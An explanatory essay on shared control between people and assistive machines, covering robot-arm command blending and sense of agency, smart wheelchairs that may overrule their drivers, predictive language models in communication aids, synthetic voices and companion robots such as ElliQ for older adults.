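A wheelchair joystick moves along two axes, but the hand of a robot arm can move along three and rotate around three. A person steering the arm by joystick therefore has to keep switching between modes: one for moving across the table, another for height, and others for the wrist and fingers. Shared autonomy reduces this work by letting the machine supply part of the movement. FEAST, the feeding robot, carries out whole steps of a meal. In many other systems, the person and the machine steer at the same time, and somebody has to decide how much each contributes.

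### Blending two commands

The usual method is a weighted average:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

Each command has a direction and a speed. The robot's share of control, α (alpha), ranges from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the robot steers alone.

Suppose a man pushes the joystick straight ahead to reach the salt, but the robot's software wrongly identifies the cup on his left as his goal. His command and the software's are equally strong and at right angles. If α is 0.25, the robot's hand moves three units forwards for every unit to the left, so it moves about 18 degrees (arctan(0.25/0.75)) away from where he pointed it. The table also shows the result when the commands are only 30 degrees apart.

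| Robot's share (α) | Departure from the user's direction, commands 90° apart | Departure, commands 30° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18° | 7° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 15° |
| 0.75 | 72° | 23° |

The same α can therefore feel very different depending on whether the robot is heading for the right object. At 0.75, the robot may seem like a smoother joystick if it is, but it drags the hand away if it isn't. If the user's and robot's commands are exactly opposed and equally weighted, they cancel out and the arm stands still.

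According to *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), many systems give the software more control (a higher α) as it becomes more confident about the user's goal. These systems do not account for whether the user wants help. A robot may therefore correctly identify the cup a woman wants and help her reach it when she would rather reach for it herself.

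The person and the robot can also take turns. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns a route from two demonstrations, such as a carer guiding it from the laundry basket to the washing machine. It follows the route alone, pauses while the user corrects its position with a joystick, and then continues from the new position. The user's corrections take full effect, but only in and slightly beyond the space the demonstrations covered. Three wheelchair users moved objects, loaded laundry and painted with it. A larger test with 20 non-disabled people compared two ways of matching the joystick to the arm's movements, so it cannot show whether people prefer taking turns to blending.

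### More help and less sense of control

Sense of agency is the experience of causing what happens through one's own actions. According to one theory, the comparator model, people compare the result they expect from an action with the result they get, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. If a man pushes forwards and sees the robot arm go 72 degrees to the left, the mismatch is large. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest that the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement could serve as a running estimate of lost agency. A robot can calculate this angle throughout the task, whereas users can answer a questionnaire only afterwards.

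They tested the idea at Carnegie Mellon University with 24 people, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The robot had the can's position and always pulled in a straight line towards it. Participants attempted the task with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, without knowing which setting was in use. After each attempt, they rated four statements, including one that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will.

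As α rose, the ratings fell and the arm's path became shorter. Across 120 attempts, the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer path. Collier and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between agency and performance. However, α affects both agency and path length. The robot's command was always the shortest route, so giving it more weight would be expected to shorten the path. The robot also never had to infer which object the person wanted, which it would have to do in a kitchen.

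The trade-off has exceptions. Agency ratings at α = 0.25 did not differ significantly from those at α = 0, so a little help may reduce agency only slightly. Some attempts with a high α had both a nearly straight path and an agency rating above neutral.

The evidence for the angle as a measure is weaker. Low ratings went with large angles, but a high α tends to produce both, so people may have been reacting to something else about the robot's help. The angle also measures how far the robot departs from the person's hand movement, which may differ from what the person intended. If a tremor throws a woman's joystick 30 degrees to one side and the robot keeps the fork on course, the angle is large even though the robot is doing what she wants. A system that reduced its help whenever the angle grew would let the fork swerve.

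### A dial that starts in the middle

In the second part of the study, participants controlled α with a dial. After practising, they grasped a tall bottle and a golf ball on a tee, making eight recorded attempts each. The researchers told them that speed did not matter. In 53.6 per cent of the 192 attempts, the average setting was at or near 0.5. In two thirds of attempts, the participant did not change the setting after starting.

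These results may not mean that most people want to share control equally, because the dial started at 0.5 every time. Anyone who preferred 0.3 had to set it again before each attempt, or take their attention off the joystick to do it on the way. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have biased people and that using the dial during a task was probably demanding. But participants had practised and could set the dial before they began, so those who left it alone during an attempt were not necessarily indifferent, and some may have been content with 0.5.

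The results cannot separate these explanations. A better test would start the dial at 0.2 for half the participants and at 0.8 for the rest. If both groups ended up near 0.5, that would be good evidence of a preference, but if each stayed near its starting point, the default would explain most of the participants' settings.

The attempts at either extreme are more informative because people had to turn the dial to reach those settings. About 20 per cent of attempts had an average setting around 1 (full automation), and fewer than 5 per cent were at 0 (full manual control). People who chose an extreme therefore chose full automation more often, even though automation had lowered the sense of agency in the first test. Since each person contributed eight attempts, a few people who strongly preferred automation could account for much of the difference.

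An earlier study suggests that people do form preferences when they have to choose a setting. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust a robot arm's assistance for themselves. All 17 settled on a setting. Collier and colleagues add that these users chose settings that performed worse than the best one available, even after trying it.

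A company that sells a robot arm has to choose a starting value for α, and many owners will probably keep it. The arm should at least remember each person's last setting instead of returning to the factory value every morning. A therapist could also start a new user at two or three different settings over the first week and see whether the user adjusts each one in the same direction.

Participants in the Carnegie Mellon study were mostly young. About 58 per cent were aged 18 to 24, and only two of the 24 were 66 or older. The researchers did not recruit participants on the basis of disability, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the findings directly to disabled users. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) supports this caution. It compared eight people with spinal cord injuries with 12 uninjured people and found that the groups differed in how they operated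 a robot arm and how difficult they found the tasks.

### What disabled users have preferred

In some experiments, disabled people have liked controlling a device themselves at least as much as letting it work automatically, even though manual control was harder. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) describes ten people with spinal cord injuries, with an average age of 41, who practised with a robot arm for three weeks. One randomly assigned group steered the arm's hand themselves, while the other clicked on an object on a screen and let the arm grasp it. The automatic method took less effort, but the manual group was more satisfied, with an average score of 2.19 against 2.00 on a scale from −3 to 3.

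That difference is small for a study of ten people, none of whom compared both methods. The automatic group also scored higher on the self-esteem part of the scale. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), a later account of the research, draws the safer conclusion that automation saved effort without making people correspondingly more satisfied.

In the 2010 study, people who needed more clicks tended to be less satisfied, and the correlation was much stronger in the automatic group (−0.90) than in the manual group (−0.30). Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own poor performance better than the machine's. If so, a robot that fails one time in ten may annoy its owner more than a joystick that she fumbles just as often.

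Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of robot errors in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* Ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, ate fruit from a robot's fork. In the version with the least automation, they chose how the fork picked up the fruit, how it approached the mouth and when. In other versions, the robot took over one of these decisions, sometimes with a deliberate mistake. Eight more people watched videos online. Neither group showed a statistically significant preference between the versions, though with so few people a real preference could have gone undetected.

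Even the least automated version was far more automated than joystick control, because the robot planned and carried out every movement. One participant who owned a robot arm without such features estimated that feeding himself a piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes, whereas trials in the study averaged a minute and a half.

A newer study, *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024), included more people of the age that eldercare serves. Its ten participants, aged 40 to 76, used a robot arm to pour popcorn kernels into a jug and put on the lid. When they steered the arm roughly into place and let software do the delicate parts, the task took an average of 328 seconds and 17 changes of mode. With the joystick alone, it took 940 seconds and about 165 changes of mode. Even so, seven of the ten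 preferred the joystick alone. The other three preferred a third arrangement, in which they steered and could ask for help at any point, with a researcher standing in for the software.

Participants said they wanted to feel independent, learn the machine and accomplish something. When one participant was told they could say "robot takeover", they replied, "I'm not a coward." A button with a different label might have felt less like giving up. Some participants also wanted information more than assistance, such as whether the lid was centred over the jug. Telling them this would have helped without moving the arm.

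The participants were unusual, however. Styler and colleagues recruited them at a sports event for disabled veterans, which attracts competitive people, and most could already drink from a cup and pour for themselves. Everyone also did the main task with the software first, so they already knew the steps when they used the joystick. None had owned a robot arm, and a challenge that is satisfying for one afternoon might be tiresome every day.

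### The case for more automation

People with the least movement may have the most to gain from automation. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, participants with more severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on questions about the robot's autonomy than participants with milder limitations. One man with paralysis from a high neck injury wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else, but said, "what I do want to control is the speed". A single setting that ranges from manual to automatic cannot represent that preference, because it would apply to route and speed alike.

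Fatigue can change what a person wants within an hour. One of Styler and colleagues' participants fell asleep before finishing the manual task, and another asked for help towards the end because of tiredness. Hands-free controls can be tiring too. In *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, users found it strenuous to hold their heads in position and make the many tiny movements that steered the arm. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) add in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* that tiredness and drooping eyelids can disrupt gaze control. A person who enjoys steering at noon may therefore need the robot to take over by supper, and handing over control has to be easy when she is exhausted.

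Automation also helps with precision. *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control* reports that partly automated control was significantly faster than manual control for tasks such as turning knobs and picking up balls. For someone with a tremor, the software can smooth the shaking by averaging her joystick movements over a short period and following their general direction, so she still chooses where the arm goes. But longer averaging makes the arm respond later, and that delay can make the device feel out of control.

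Steering every movement can also use up time and strength that a person would rather spend on something else. If a woman takes 45 minutes to eat one piece of fruit because she is controlling the fork herself, she has less of the morning left for other things. *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* describes interviews in which seven disabled people said a home robot could let them do what they wanted, when they wanted, without waiting for helpers. Automating the fork would lower the woman's sense of agency over the arm but increase her autonomy over the day. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the task. She might let the robot load the washing machine but insist on holding the paintbrush herself.

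### Wheelchairs that help with steering

A wheelchair carries its user, so a steering error moves the user too. In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a powered wheelchair with 21 non-disabled people aged 18 to 45. Participants travelled around whiteboards and inflatable figures in a narrow corridor, first steering by hand, then with the chair driving itself, and finally with shared control. In the shared mode, the chair followed a planned route that participants could adjust with a joystick.

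Fifteen people preferred shared control, six preferred manual control and nobody preferred full automation. Shared control took 73 seconds on average, compared with 92 for manual control, and required far less joystick use. There were 18 collisions with shared control, 27 with manual control and 158 with full automation. The difference between shared and manual control was not statistically significant, and everyone used shared control last, after driving the course four times. The fully automated chair hit something nearly four times per run, which easily explains why people disliked it. Some might have preferred a more capable self-driving chair.

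People who had used a joystick or wheelchair before tended to prefer manual control, and experienced wheelchair users are the people most likely to be offered such a chair. Several participants also complained that the chair reacted late, so they pushed harder and then overcorrected.

The chair's method of sharing control raises another problem for disabled drivers. Xu and colleagues designed it to give the user's direction more weight when the user gives commands more often, assuming that frequent commands show a stronger wish to steer. A man with weak hands who makes one careful push might therefore get little influence, while a tremor could be mistaken for a strong wish to steer. Xu and colleagues did not test either case.

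Older people have driven a few smart wheelchairs. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes an earlier trial of a different chair with 18 people aged 36 to 84. Most were older, and all had physical or cognitive disabilities. Some could not finish a household course when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished when it shared the steering. However, people with good cognitive abilities may have fought the assistance.

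How and colleagues' own wheelchair leaves the steering to the driver. A camera detects obstacles ahead, and the chair blocks movement only in their direction. If the chair stays stopped for about two seconds, a voice suggests a way round, such as "try turning left". Five care home residents enrolled in the trial and two completed it, a 69-year-old with mild cognitive impairment and a 62-year-old with moderate impairment. Both had fewer collisions with the system and found driving less demanding, although neither finished the course faster. The share of right turns the 69-year-old made without a collision rose from 10 to 100 per cent. The drivers were free to ignore the spoken suggestions, and followed 77 and 56 per cent of them respectively.

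Other designers have assigned control by diagnosis. *Wheelchair Navigation System for Disabled and Elderly People* describes a chair that drives itself if the user has a severe cognitive or motor impairment, and otherwise lets the user steer with a joystick. But a woman whose hands are too weak for a joystick may still know which way she wants to go, perhaps past the aviary instead of along the shortest corridor. She needs another way to give directions, and the chair should follow them.

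### When a wheelchair may overrule its user

A wheelchair should normally respond to danger by stopping, because stopping rules out one movement and leaves the user to choose another, whereas steering against her wishes takes her somewhere she did not choose. Such steering is justified if stopping would itself be dangerous, for instance on a railway crossing, and only until the chair is clear.

Danger to other people is the strongest reason to intervene. If a resident drives her wheelchair towards a man with a walking frame, she may be willing to risk a collision herself, but she cannot accept the risk of a broken hip for him. The chair may stop her whether or not she has the capacity to make decisions about her own safety.

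The intervention should still be no greater than the danger requires. How and colleagues set their chair to stop with about 40 centimetres between its footrests and an obstacle, and left the ability to pull up to a table for future versions. In a dining room, that distance would protect people's ankles but keep the driver too far from the table to eat. It would be better for the chair to slow to a crawl near people, let the driver continue into free space, and stop only when somebody is in the way.

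A different rule should apply when only the user is at risk. Suppose a woman wants to cross a bumpy lawn to see the roses, and the chair could tip over. Soft paternalism is enough here, so the chair can stop and warn her, but it should let her go if she understands the danger and still wants to cross. When there is no time to discuss the hazard, such as when she is about to reverse off a step she cannot see, the chair should stop first and explain afterwards.

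If she cannot understand the danger even with support, someone else has to decide, and must also consider the harm of keeping her still. How and colleagues report that many institutions ban powered wheelchairs entirely because they fear accidents involving residents with cognitive impairments. A resident who cannot propel a manual chair then has to wait for someone to push her. A powered chair that sometimes blocks forward movement restricts her much less than having no powered chair, and the added mobility justifies a few scraped door frames.

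A care home manager might object that no risk affects the user alone. If a user falls on the lawn, staff will have to lift her, and her daughter will be distressed. But almost anything an older person does could worry a relative, so if worry counted as harm to others, she could take no risks of her own. Possible injury to a care worker is a more serious concern, but the home can deal with it by providing a hoist and agreeing on a safer route across the lawn, without disabling the joystick.

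Sensors also miss obstacles and raise false alarms. The camera used by How and colleagues could not see behind or beside the chair, and they expected daylight to reduce its accuracy. A false alarm could stop the chair outside a lift and strand the resident, so she needs an override she can operate herself. When the software cannot distinguish a visitor from a coat stand, the override should let her move forwards slowly enough for most visitors to step aside and for her to stop if one doesn't.

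## Helping a person speak in their own words

Software can help a person speak as well as steer. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) ranges from picture books to devices that read typed words aloud, and many of these devices now predict what the user wants to say. A device that acts on a wrong prediction may tell a care worker that a resident wants something she doesn't, in a voice that everyone takes to be hers.

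### Why speed matters

People using augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) typically produce 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in speech, according to *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026). A 12-word reply therefore takes about 48 seconds at 15 words a minute and about 5 seconds at 150. People who type with their eyes manage roughly ten words a minute, according to *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026), so the same reply takes them about 72 seconds. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) cites speeds as low as two words a minute, at which the reply takes six minutes.

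By the time a person has composed a message on a speaking device, the conversation has often moved on. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, note that people who use these devices mostly respond to others, in turns of one or two words. Such short turns are enough to order a coffee, and a device can store that order in advance, but they are not enough to describe a grandson's wedding or explain why a new medicine makes one feel sick.

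Slow speech can also hide what a person wants. For *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) interviewed people with aphasia, a language impairment that affects about a third of stroke survivors. A 46-year-old man said that after failing several times to make himself understood, he would give up or agree with the other person, even if that wasn't what he meant. A care worker who took his "yes" at face value would record the wrong preference.

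In advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, losing the ability to communicate often determines whether a person continues or ends life-sustaining treatment, according to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. Eye and head trackers become harder to use as muscle control fades, so people may need the most help from software late in the illness.

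### How much of the sentence the model writes

Suppose a woman wants to tell a care worker, "I want to eat in my room today." Language models can help her in several ways, which differ widely in how much of the wording she chooses herself.

| Kind of help | What she enters | What the model supplies | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word completion | The first letters of each word | The remaining letters | She overlooks a wrong word |
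| Abbreviation expansion | "i w t e i m r t" | The rest of every word | "I want to exercise in my room today" |
| Keywords | "eat, room, today" | Grammar, and the links between the words | "I ate in my room today" |
| Continuation | "I want to eat" | The rest of the sentence | "I want to eat with the others" |
| Automatic reply | Nothing, or one press to accept | The whole message | "Lunch sounds lovely, thank you!" |

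The wrong sentences are all fluent, so the care worker has no reason to doubt them. Only the woman can tell when one is wrong, and correcting it may take her longer than typing the sentence herself would have.

Griffiths and colleagues are most worried about automatic replies. They compare these replies to facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard, supposedly to help them point at letters. In blinded tests, the messages overwhelmingly came from the helper. To show how a device could do something similar, Griffiths and colleagues had ChatGPT play an AAC user in a chat about rain and a pub crawl. It answered cheerfully, although no user had supplied an opinion on either. They then gave it a few personal facts, such as a liking for Marvel comics and a home in Mansfield, and it turned them into small talk on request. A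 relative or carer could write such a profile and describe the person inaccurately.

The comparison is fair if a device speaks without its user's involvement, or if the user cannot understand what it is about to say. A woman with advanced dementia might press a button because it lights up, and staff would then treat the polite sentence it plays as her decision. The comparison is much weaker for someone who reads a suggestion, understands it and can easily reject it. People have always borrowed words from greetings cards, proverbs and their spouses to say what they mean.

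### A model trained on one man's conversations

A model adapted to how its user talks should need less correcting. Tobias Weinberg and colleagues tested this on Weinberg himself, who lost his speech to a neuromotor disease as a teenager and has used AAC full time for over a decade. He usually types on his phone in large letters and shows people the screen.

From November 2024 to May 2025, an app stored everything Weinberg typed in face-to-face conversation, 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words. The team used most of these messages to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They split each message after every word to teach the model to predict the rest of a sentence from its beginning. Given "hello," for example, it had to predict "how are you?" Weinberg chose this model because it sounded most like him, including in the way he mixed English and Argentine Spanish.

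He then used the app as his main means of communication from June to August 2025. After nearly every word, it suggested a continuation. He could accept the suggestion up to any word, or ignore it and keep typing. The model received only the message he was typing, not the conversation before it.

Weinberg accepted a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3 per cent. When he did, he used an average of 7.5 words from it, most often one and at most 55. If his messages were about as long as before, the model wrote roughly 2 per cent of his words.

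The researchers did not count every rejection, because the app made so many suggestions that ignoring them was normal, but they give figures for two occasions. While helping a friend fix computer code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which added five words in total. During more than two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions. In 114 of the 153 messages with an accepted suggestion, he took every word offered, which Weinberg and colleagues see as a sign that the model matched his intentions. But that figure leaves out the thousands of messages in which he accepted no suggestions.

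He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without. His speed varied greatly from message to message, and he chose when to use the suggestions, so they may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers call the improvement marginal.

The model helped him most when he was explaining something he had explained before. At one meeting about his research, he accepted nine suggestions in full, totaling 74 words. An older woman who has to repeat her medical history to every new doctor might benefit in the same way, but she would gain little in a quick exchange about where her glasses are.

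### What the training data left out and what it gave away

Weinberg began to censor himself within two weeks after logging began. He swore less, avoided dark jokes and stopped gossiping with the doorman, partly because he did not want the model to learn these habits. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour, so that no record would exist. Similarly, a care home resident who suspects that the home can read her messages may not complain about a member of staff, and she would then appear satisfied in the record.

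The second problem arose when the team prepared the data. They took out messages that Weinberg did not want to disclose, and an automatic filter for offensive language removed 269 more, which made the model politer than he is. He had a good reason for this, since he did not trust the model to swear at the right moment and preferred to do that himself. He could still type whatever he liked, but for someone who types ten words a minute, writing a sentence the model never suggests takes far more effort than choosing one it does. Over time, her language may become as mild as the model's.

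The third problem was that private details appeared in front of the wrong people. When Weinberg started to tell his family history, the model completed it with accurate facts that he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months. It also suggested mentioning his religious background while he was introducing himself to an academic. Such suggestions could cause trouble even if he did not accept them, because people were reading his screen as he typed, and some attributed the suggested words to him before he had chosen them. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

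These experiences are Weinberg's alone, and he helped design the app to suit himself. He reads well, has no cognitive impairment, and types on an ordinary phone keyboard about twice as fast as most AAC users. His diary can show that self-censorship and unwanted disclosure happen, and how, but not how common they are. A person who types with her eyes could gain more from each accepted suggestion, because every letter takes her more effort, but she would also have to read the suggestions with eyes already tired from typing. The study did not measure the effort of reading suggestions, even for Weinberg.

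### Whose voice comes out

Even when the words are a person's own, the synthetic voice that speaks them may not sound like that person. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries about their synthetic voices, after rejecting most of the 692 responses they received as fraudulent, automated or impossible to verify. Three quarters of the 53 said it was important that their voice reflect their cultural identity. Personalising the voice was a common frustration, and 57 per cent rated the ease of doing so at 1 or 2 out of 5. People born outside the United States were less satisfied with their voice than those born there (averages of 2.70 and 3.58), and non-binary respondents were less satisfied than men and women.

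The researchers then interviewed six AAC users and generated new voices from their descriptions and their answers to questions about their background. A 36-year-old Black man, who said his usual device sounded like a white man and a robot, chose a voice that reminded him of his late stepfather. He told the researchers that in 31 years no synthetic voice had sounded like him.

However, a culturally accurate voice did not suit everyone. One Argentine man had spoken for years through a Mexican voice called Rodrigo and had built a radio career with it. When he sent friends a recording of a new Argentine voice, they told him it wasn't him. Another participant agreed that her new voices fitted her identity, then admitted that she had no clear idea what she wanted and "had to give you something". As her answer shows, people sometimes state a preference because someone has asked for one. A new voice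 therefore needs a trial of several weeks, with the old one still available.

Age may change what people want from a speech device's voice. Someone who loses her speech at 75 has spoken in her own voice for most of her life, and her family remembers it. One survey respondent worked with a speech therapist to match the device's pitch and tone to recordings from before a stroke, and called the result "emotional but worth it". A person newly diagnosed with motor neurone disease can record her speech while it is still clear, a process known as voice banking. But the recording can be tiring. Another respondent struggled to finish the recordings for Apple's version and found the result too American-sounding to use.

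Even a good voice may change after a software update. Weinberg spent a long time refining an Argentine voice from ElevenLabs, but after an update the accent sometimes changed in the middle of a sentence. The researchers argue that a provider should keep earlier versions and ask for consent before changing a voice. This seems a modest demand, since a husband who has just got used to his wife's new voice should not have to get used to another because of a software update.

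### Older people and aphasia

None of the people in the voice survey was over 54. Mao and colleagues' participants came closer to the age of most people in eldercare. The 11 people with aphasia were aged 46 to 76. Three were over 65, but only one of them, a 72-year-old woman, was among the eight who tried the prototypes.

People with motor neurone disease usually know which words they want but cannot produce them quickly, whereas people with aphasia may be unable to find the word, build the sentence or read a device's suggestions. One study participant compared searching for words to running a marathon.

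The prototype that participants trusted most built sentences from keywords. The user chose whether to make a request, ask a question or state a fact, and then entered two to four words. The program offered three sentences and could read them aloud. A 50-year-old man who usually answered in single words was delighted with the result. The 72-year-old woman did not think it would harm her independence, because the computer was "just helping to make sure the other person understands". Another participant said that being able to choose among several sentences and edit them removed his worries about autonomy.

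The program also misinterpreted what people meant. A woman who wanted to ask about buying a ticket entered "employee, date, theater", and one of the sentences it offered was a question about whether the employee was working at the theater that day. In another prototype, which helped people tell stories, a man said he had gone to London "for to eat", and the program wrote in its summary that he had celebrated Eid there. Both programs used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far behind current models. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can reliably infer that someone wants a ticket from three keywords that don't mention one.

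Several participants wanted shorter sentences, even though the developers had set a limit of ten words. Models trained on general feedback tend to be wordy, and here the extra words make sentences harder for the user to check. One prototype also drew a picture of what the user had said, as another way to check it. When the 72-year-old said "Sunday", it drew an ice cream sundae, and she was glad to have caught the mistake. She found the extra steps tiring but necessary.

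Mao and colleagues operated the prototypes for the participants over video calls, so the study cannot show whether people with aphasia could use them alone or quickly enough for a conversation. It also did not examine Parkinson's disease, which often makes speech quiet and indistinct while leaving people able to choose their own words. They may need clearer sound more than suggested sentences.

### Giving up some authorship for speed

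Some people knowingly let a model choose their words. In *Why So Serious?* (2024), five AAC users tried to make jokes in conversation with a researcher, using four interfaces. One let users select parts of the conversation for the joke to build on. Another was fully automatic, listening to the conversation and proposing a joke without any input. Two of the four people who tried the automatic version liked it best because it was simple. One of them let it answer when the researcher asked for her opinion of pineapple on pizza. She said the AI matched her intentions "and also influenced it".

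The other two were less willing to let the system write for them. One asked the automatic interface for a new joke at least 24 times, used three of its suggestions after editing them, and otherwise wrote their own. The other typed every comment, partly because an on-screen keyboard covered the suggestions. The interface in which users selected parts of the conversation got the best ratings for matching what people meant. With so few participants, the study shows only that preferences differ and that some people value a timely joke more than writing it themselves.

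A woman who lets a device finish her joke so that she can get a laugh before everyone leaves the table is still directing her own conversation. Her choice deserves respect because autonomy includes deciding which tasks to delegate. Requiring her to compose every word would be paternalistic if the only purpose were to protect her authenticity.

Suggested text calls for caution, first because it can change what people mean to say. When Weinberg was describing a study of a person with cerebral palsy, the model added that the themes in the responses were analysed later. He had not planned to mention this, but he accepted the phrase because it was accurate. His team also cites experiments in which opinionated writing assistants influenced both what people wrote and what they later believed. The second reason is that listeners act on some statements. Nobody will rearrange a woman's care because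 of a joke about pineapple, but they may if her device says that she is happy to move to a smaller room. She should choose more of the wording herself when listeners will rely more heavily on it as evidence of what she wants.

Listeners can also reduce the need for the trade. A 51-year-old woman in Mao and colleagues' study said people turned to her husband for answers even though she could speak: "They just need to wait for me to finish." A care worker who waits 48 seconds gets the resident's own reply, without software having to guess it. A home may be short of staff time, but if it buys predictive software to avoid that wait, it should recognise that this is the reason.

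### Choices for the designer and the user

Showing a single suggestion suits fast conversation because it is quick to read. Three are better when the user's input is ambiguous, as with "eat, room, today", because at least one is more likely to be right. Frisch and colleagues point out that each extra option takes mental effort to read and, in some single-switch systems, requires more presses. Accepting a suggestion word by word, as Weinberg did, lets a user keep a good beginning and discard a bad end, but it is less useful for someone who cannot easily select a particular word.

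Automatic suggestions save the user an action, which matters if every action is a deliberate blink. Suggestions shown only on request interrupt less and are less likely to reveal something private. A sensible design lets the user turn automatic suggestions on and off with her usual input method.

Frisch and colleagues propose that a device could offer longer suggestions when it detects that the user is tired. People with ALS, for example, might want little prediction in the morning and whole sentences by evening. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it with users. It also carries a risk, because users would get the longest suggestions when they are least able to check them and more likely to accept a sentence that is only nearly right. It would be safer for the device to offer the change and make it only if the user agrees.

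Storing more conversations helps a model sound like its user, but it creates a record she may regret. At a minimum, she should be able to pause the recording, delete what she has just said, and decide whether relatives or staff can read any of it. Running the model on her own device would avoid sending her conversations to a company, although the smaller models Weinberg tried for this purpose often sounded generic.

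Weinberg and colleagues suggest several small models for different parts of a person's life, so that family stories would not appear during a medical appointment. The device would then need a way to identify who was present. It could use a microphone or camera, with a further loss of privacy, or the user could enter the information. Weinberg found that labelling each conversation as it happened distracted him from the people he was talking to, and he stopped doing it. Two or three settings that stay in place until the user changes them, such as "family" and "everyone else", might be manageable.

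Finally, the designer has to decide what to tell the listener about who chose the words. Without any signal, a care worker cannot tell a sentence the resident composed from one she accepted with a single press. But labelling every sentence could also do harm. Frisch and colleagues warn that listeners may wrongly conclude that the AI controls the message, and staff who already doubt a resident's competence could use the label as a reason to ignore her. Hiding suggestions from the listener until the user accepts them would prevent some of the confusion Weinberg experienced. Beyond that, a short explanation to regular carers is probably enough for everyday talk, with a visible mark only on replies the device produced without any words from the user.

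Decisions with serious consequences need a direct check with the person. If a resident appears to agree to move rooms through a device that suggests wording, the care worker can ask her to turn the suggestions off, ask the question again in different words, and give her time to answer in whatever way she finds easiest, including a nod or a single typed word. A short answer in her own words, such as "no, like window", is better evidence of what she wants than a polished paragraph that she only accepted.

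## Talking with older people: companions and assistants

Companions talk to their users, often without being asked, unlike speaking devices, which talk on a user's behalf. One of the best known is ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics for older people who live alone. It has a lamp-shaped head with no face, which swivels and lights up when it speaks, and a touch screen beside it. It uses a camera and a microphone to detect when somebody enters the room.

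*Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how a robot fits into the day of Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in New York State. In the morning it greets him, asks how he slept, tells him the weather and may suggest exercise. Later he can look at pictures of the Grand Canyon or join an online bingo game with hundreds of other people. The robot also gives reminders and connects video calls from relatives. Sometimes he has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

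*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robot's software uses the user's earlier responses, apparent mood and habits to decide when to speak and what to suggest. Outsiders cannot check how it does this. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots* notes that the software is proprietary and changes every three or four weeks.

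### What a companion has to get right

ElliQ differs from a voice assistant such as Alexa mainly because it speaks first, and users disagree about whether they like this. Broadbent and colleagues report that the prompts surprised or annoyed some people. According to company figures in McKnight's Senior Living, users accepted 60 per cent of its unprompted suggestions. The other 40 per cent are hard to interpret, because "no" to a stretching exercise may mean not now, not that exercise, or stop asking. A robot can find out which by following up with "Shall I ask another day?"

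Intuition Robotics limits how often its robot ElliQ may approach a user each day, according to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyzes the company's ethics code, and two of its co-authors are from the company. If a relative suggests a goal, such as walking more, ElliQ must get the user's agreement before promoting it. Both are good rules, but a user who likes silence until noon still needs a way to set those quiet hours herself.

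How a robot addresses people matters too. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) describes how ElliQ asked Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow, whether it could call her Peanut. She was delighted, and calls it Sweetie. But the robot had first said that they were friends now and that friends use nicknames, which makes the request awkward to refuse. Asking "What would you like me to call you?" would let someone who prefers formality choose a name like "Mrs Hall".

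A companion robot that remembers details of a user's life may bring up subjects the user finds painful. One widow may like it to mention her husband at breakfast, while another finds this unbearable. ElliQ's users can ask it to forget details, but a robot that has forgotten the husband's death might ask the second widow how he is. She needs it to remember that he died and avoid mentioning him.

Some people do not want a machine's company. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises a British and Japanese study in which participants saw some value in a companion robot but worried about shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact. If a resident declines, her care home should not ask her again every week just because it has already paid for the robot.

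### Elderspeak

Elderspeak is the simplified, over-familiar speech that people often use with older adults. A talking companion or assistant can reproduce all of its typical features: a high, sing-song pitch, very short sentences, pet names, praise for ordinary acts, and "we" in place of "you", as in "Are we ready for our bath?"

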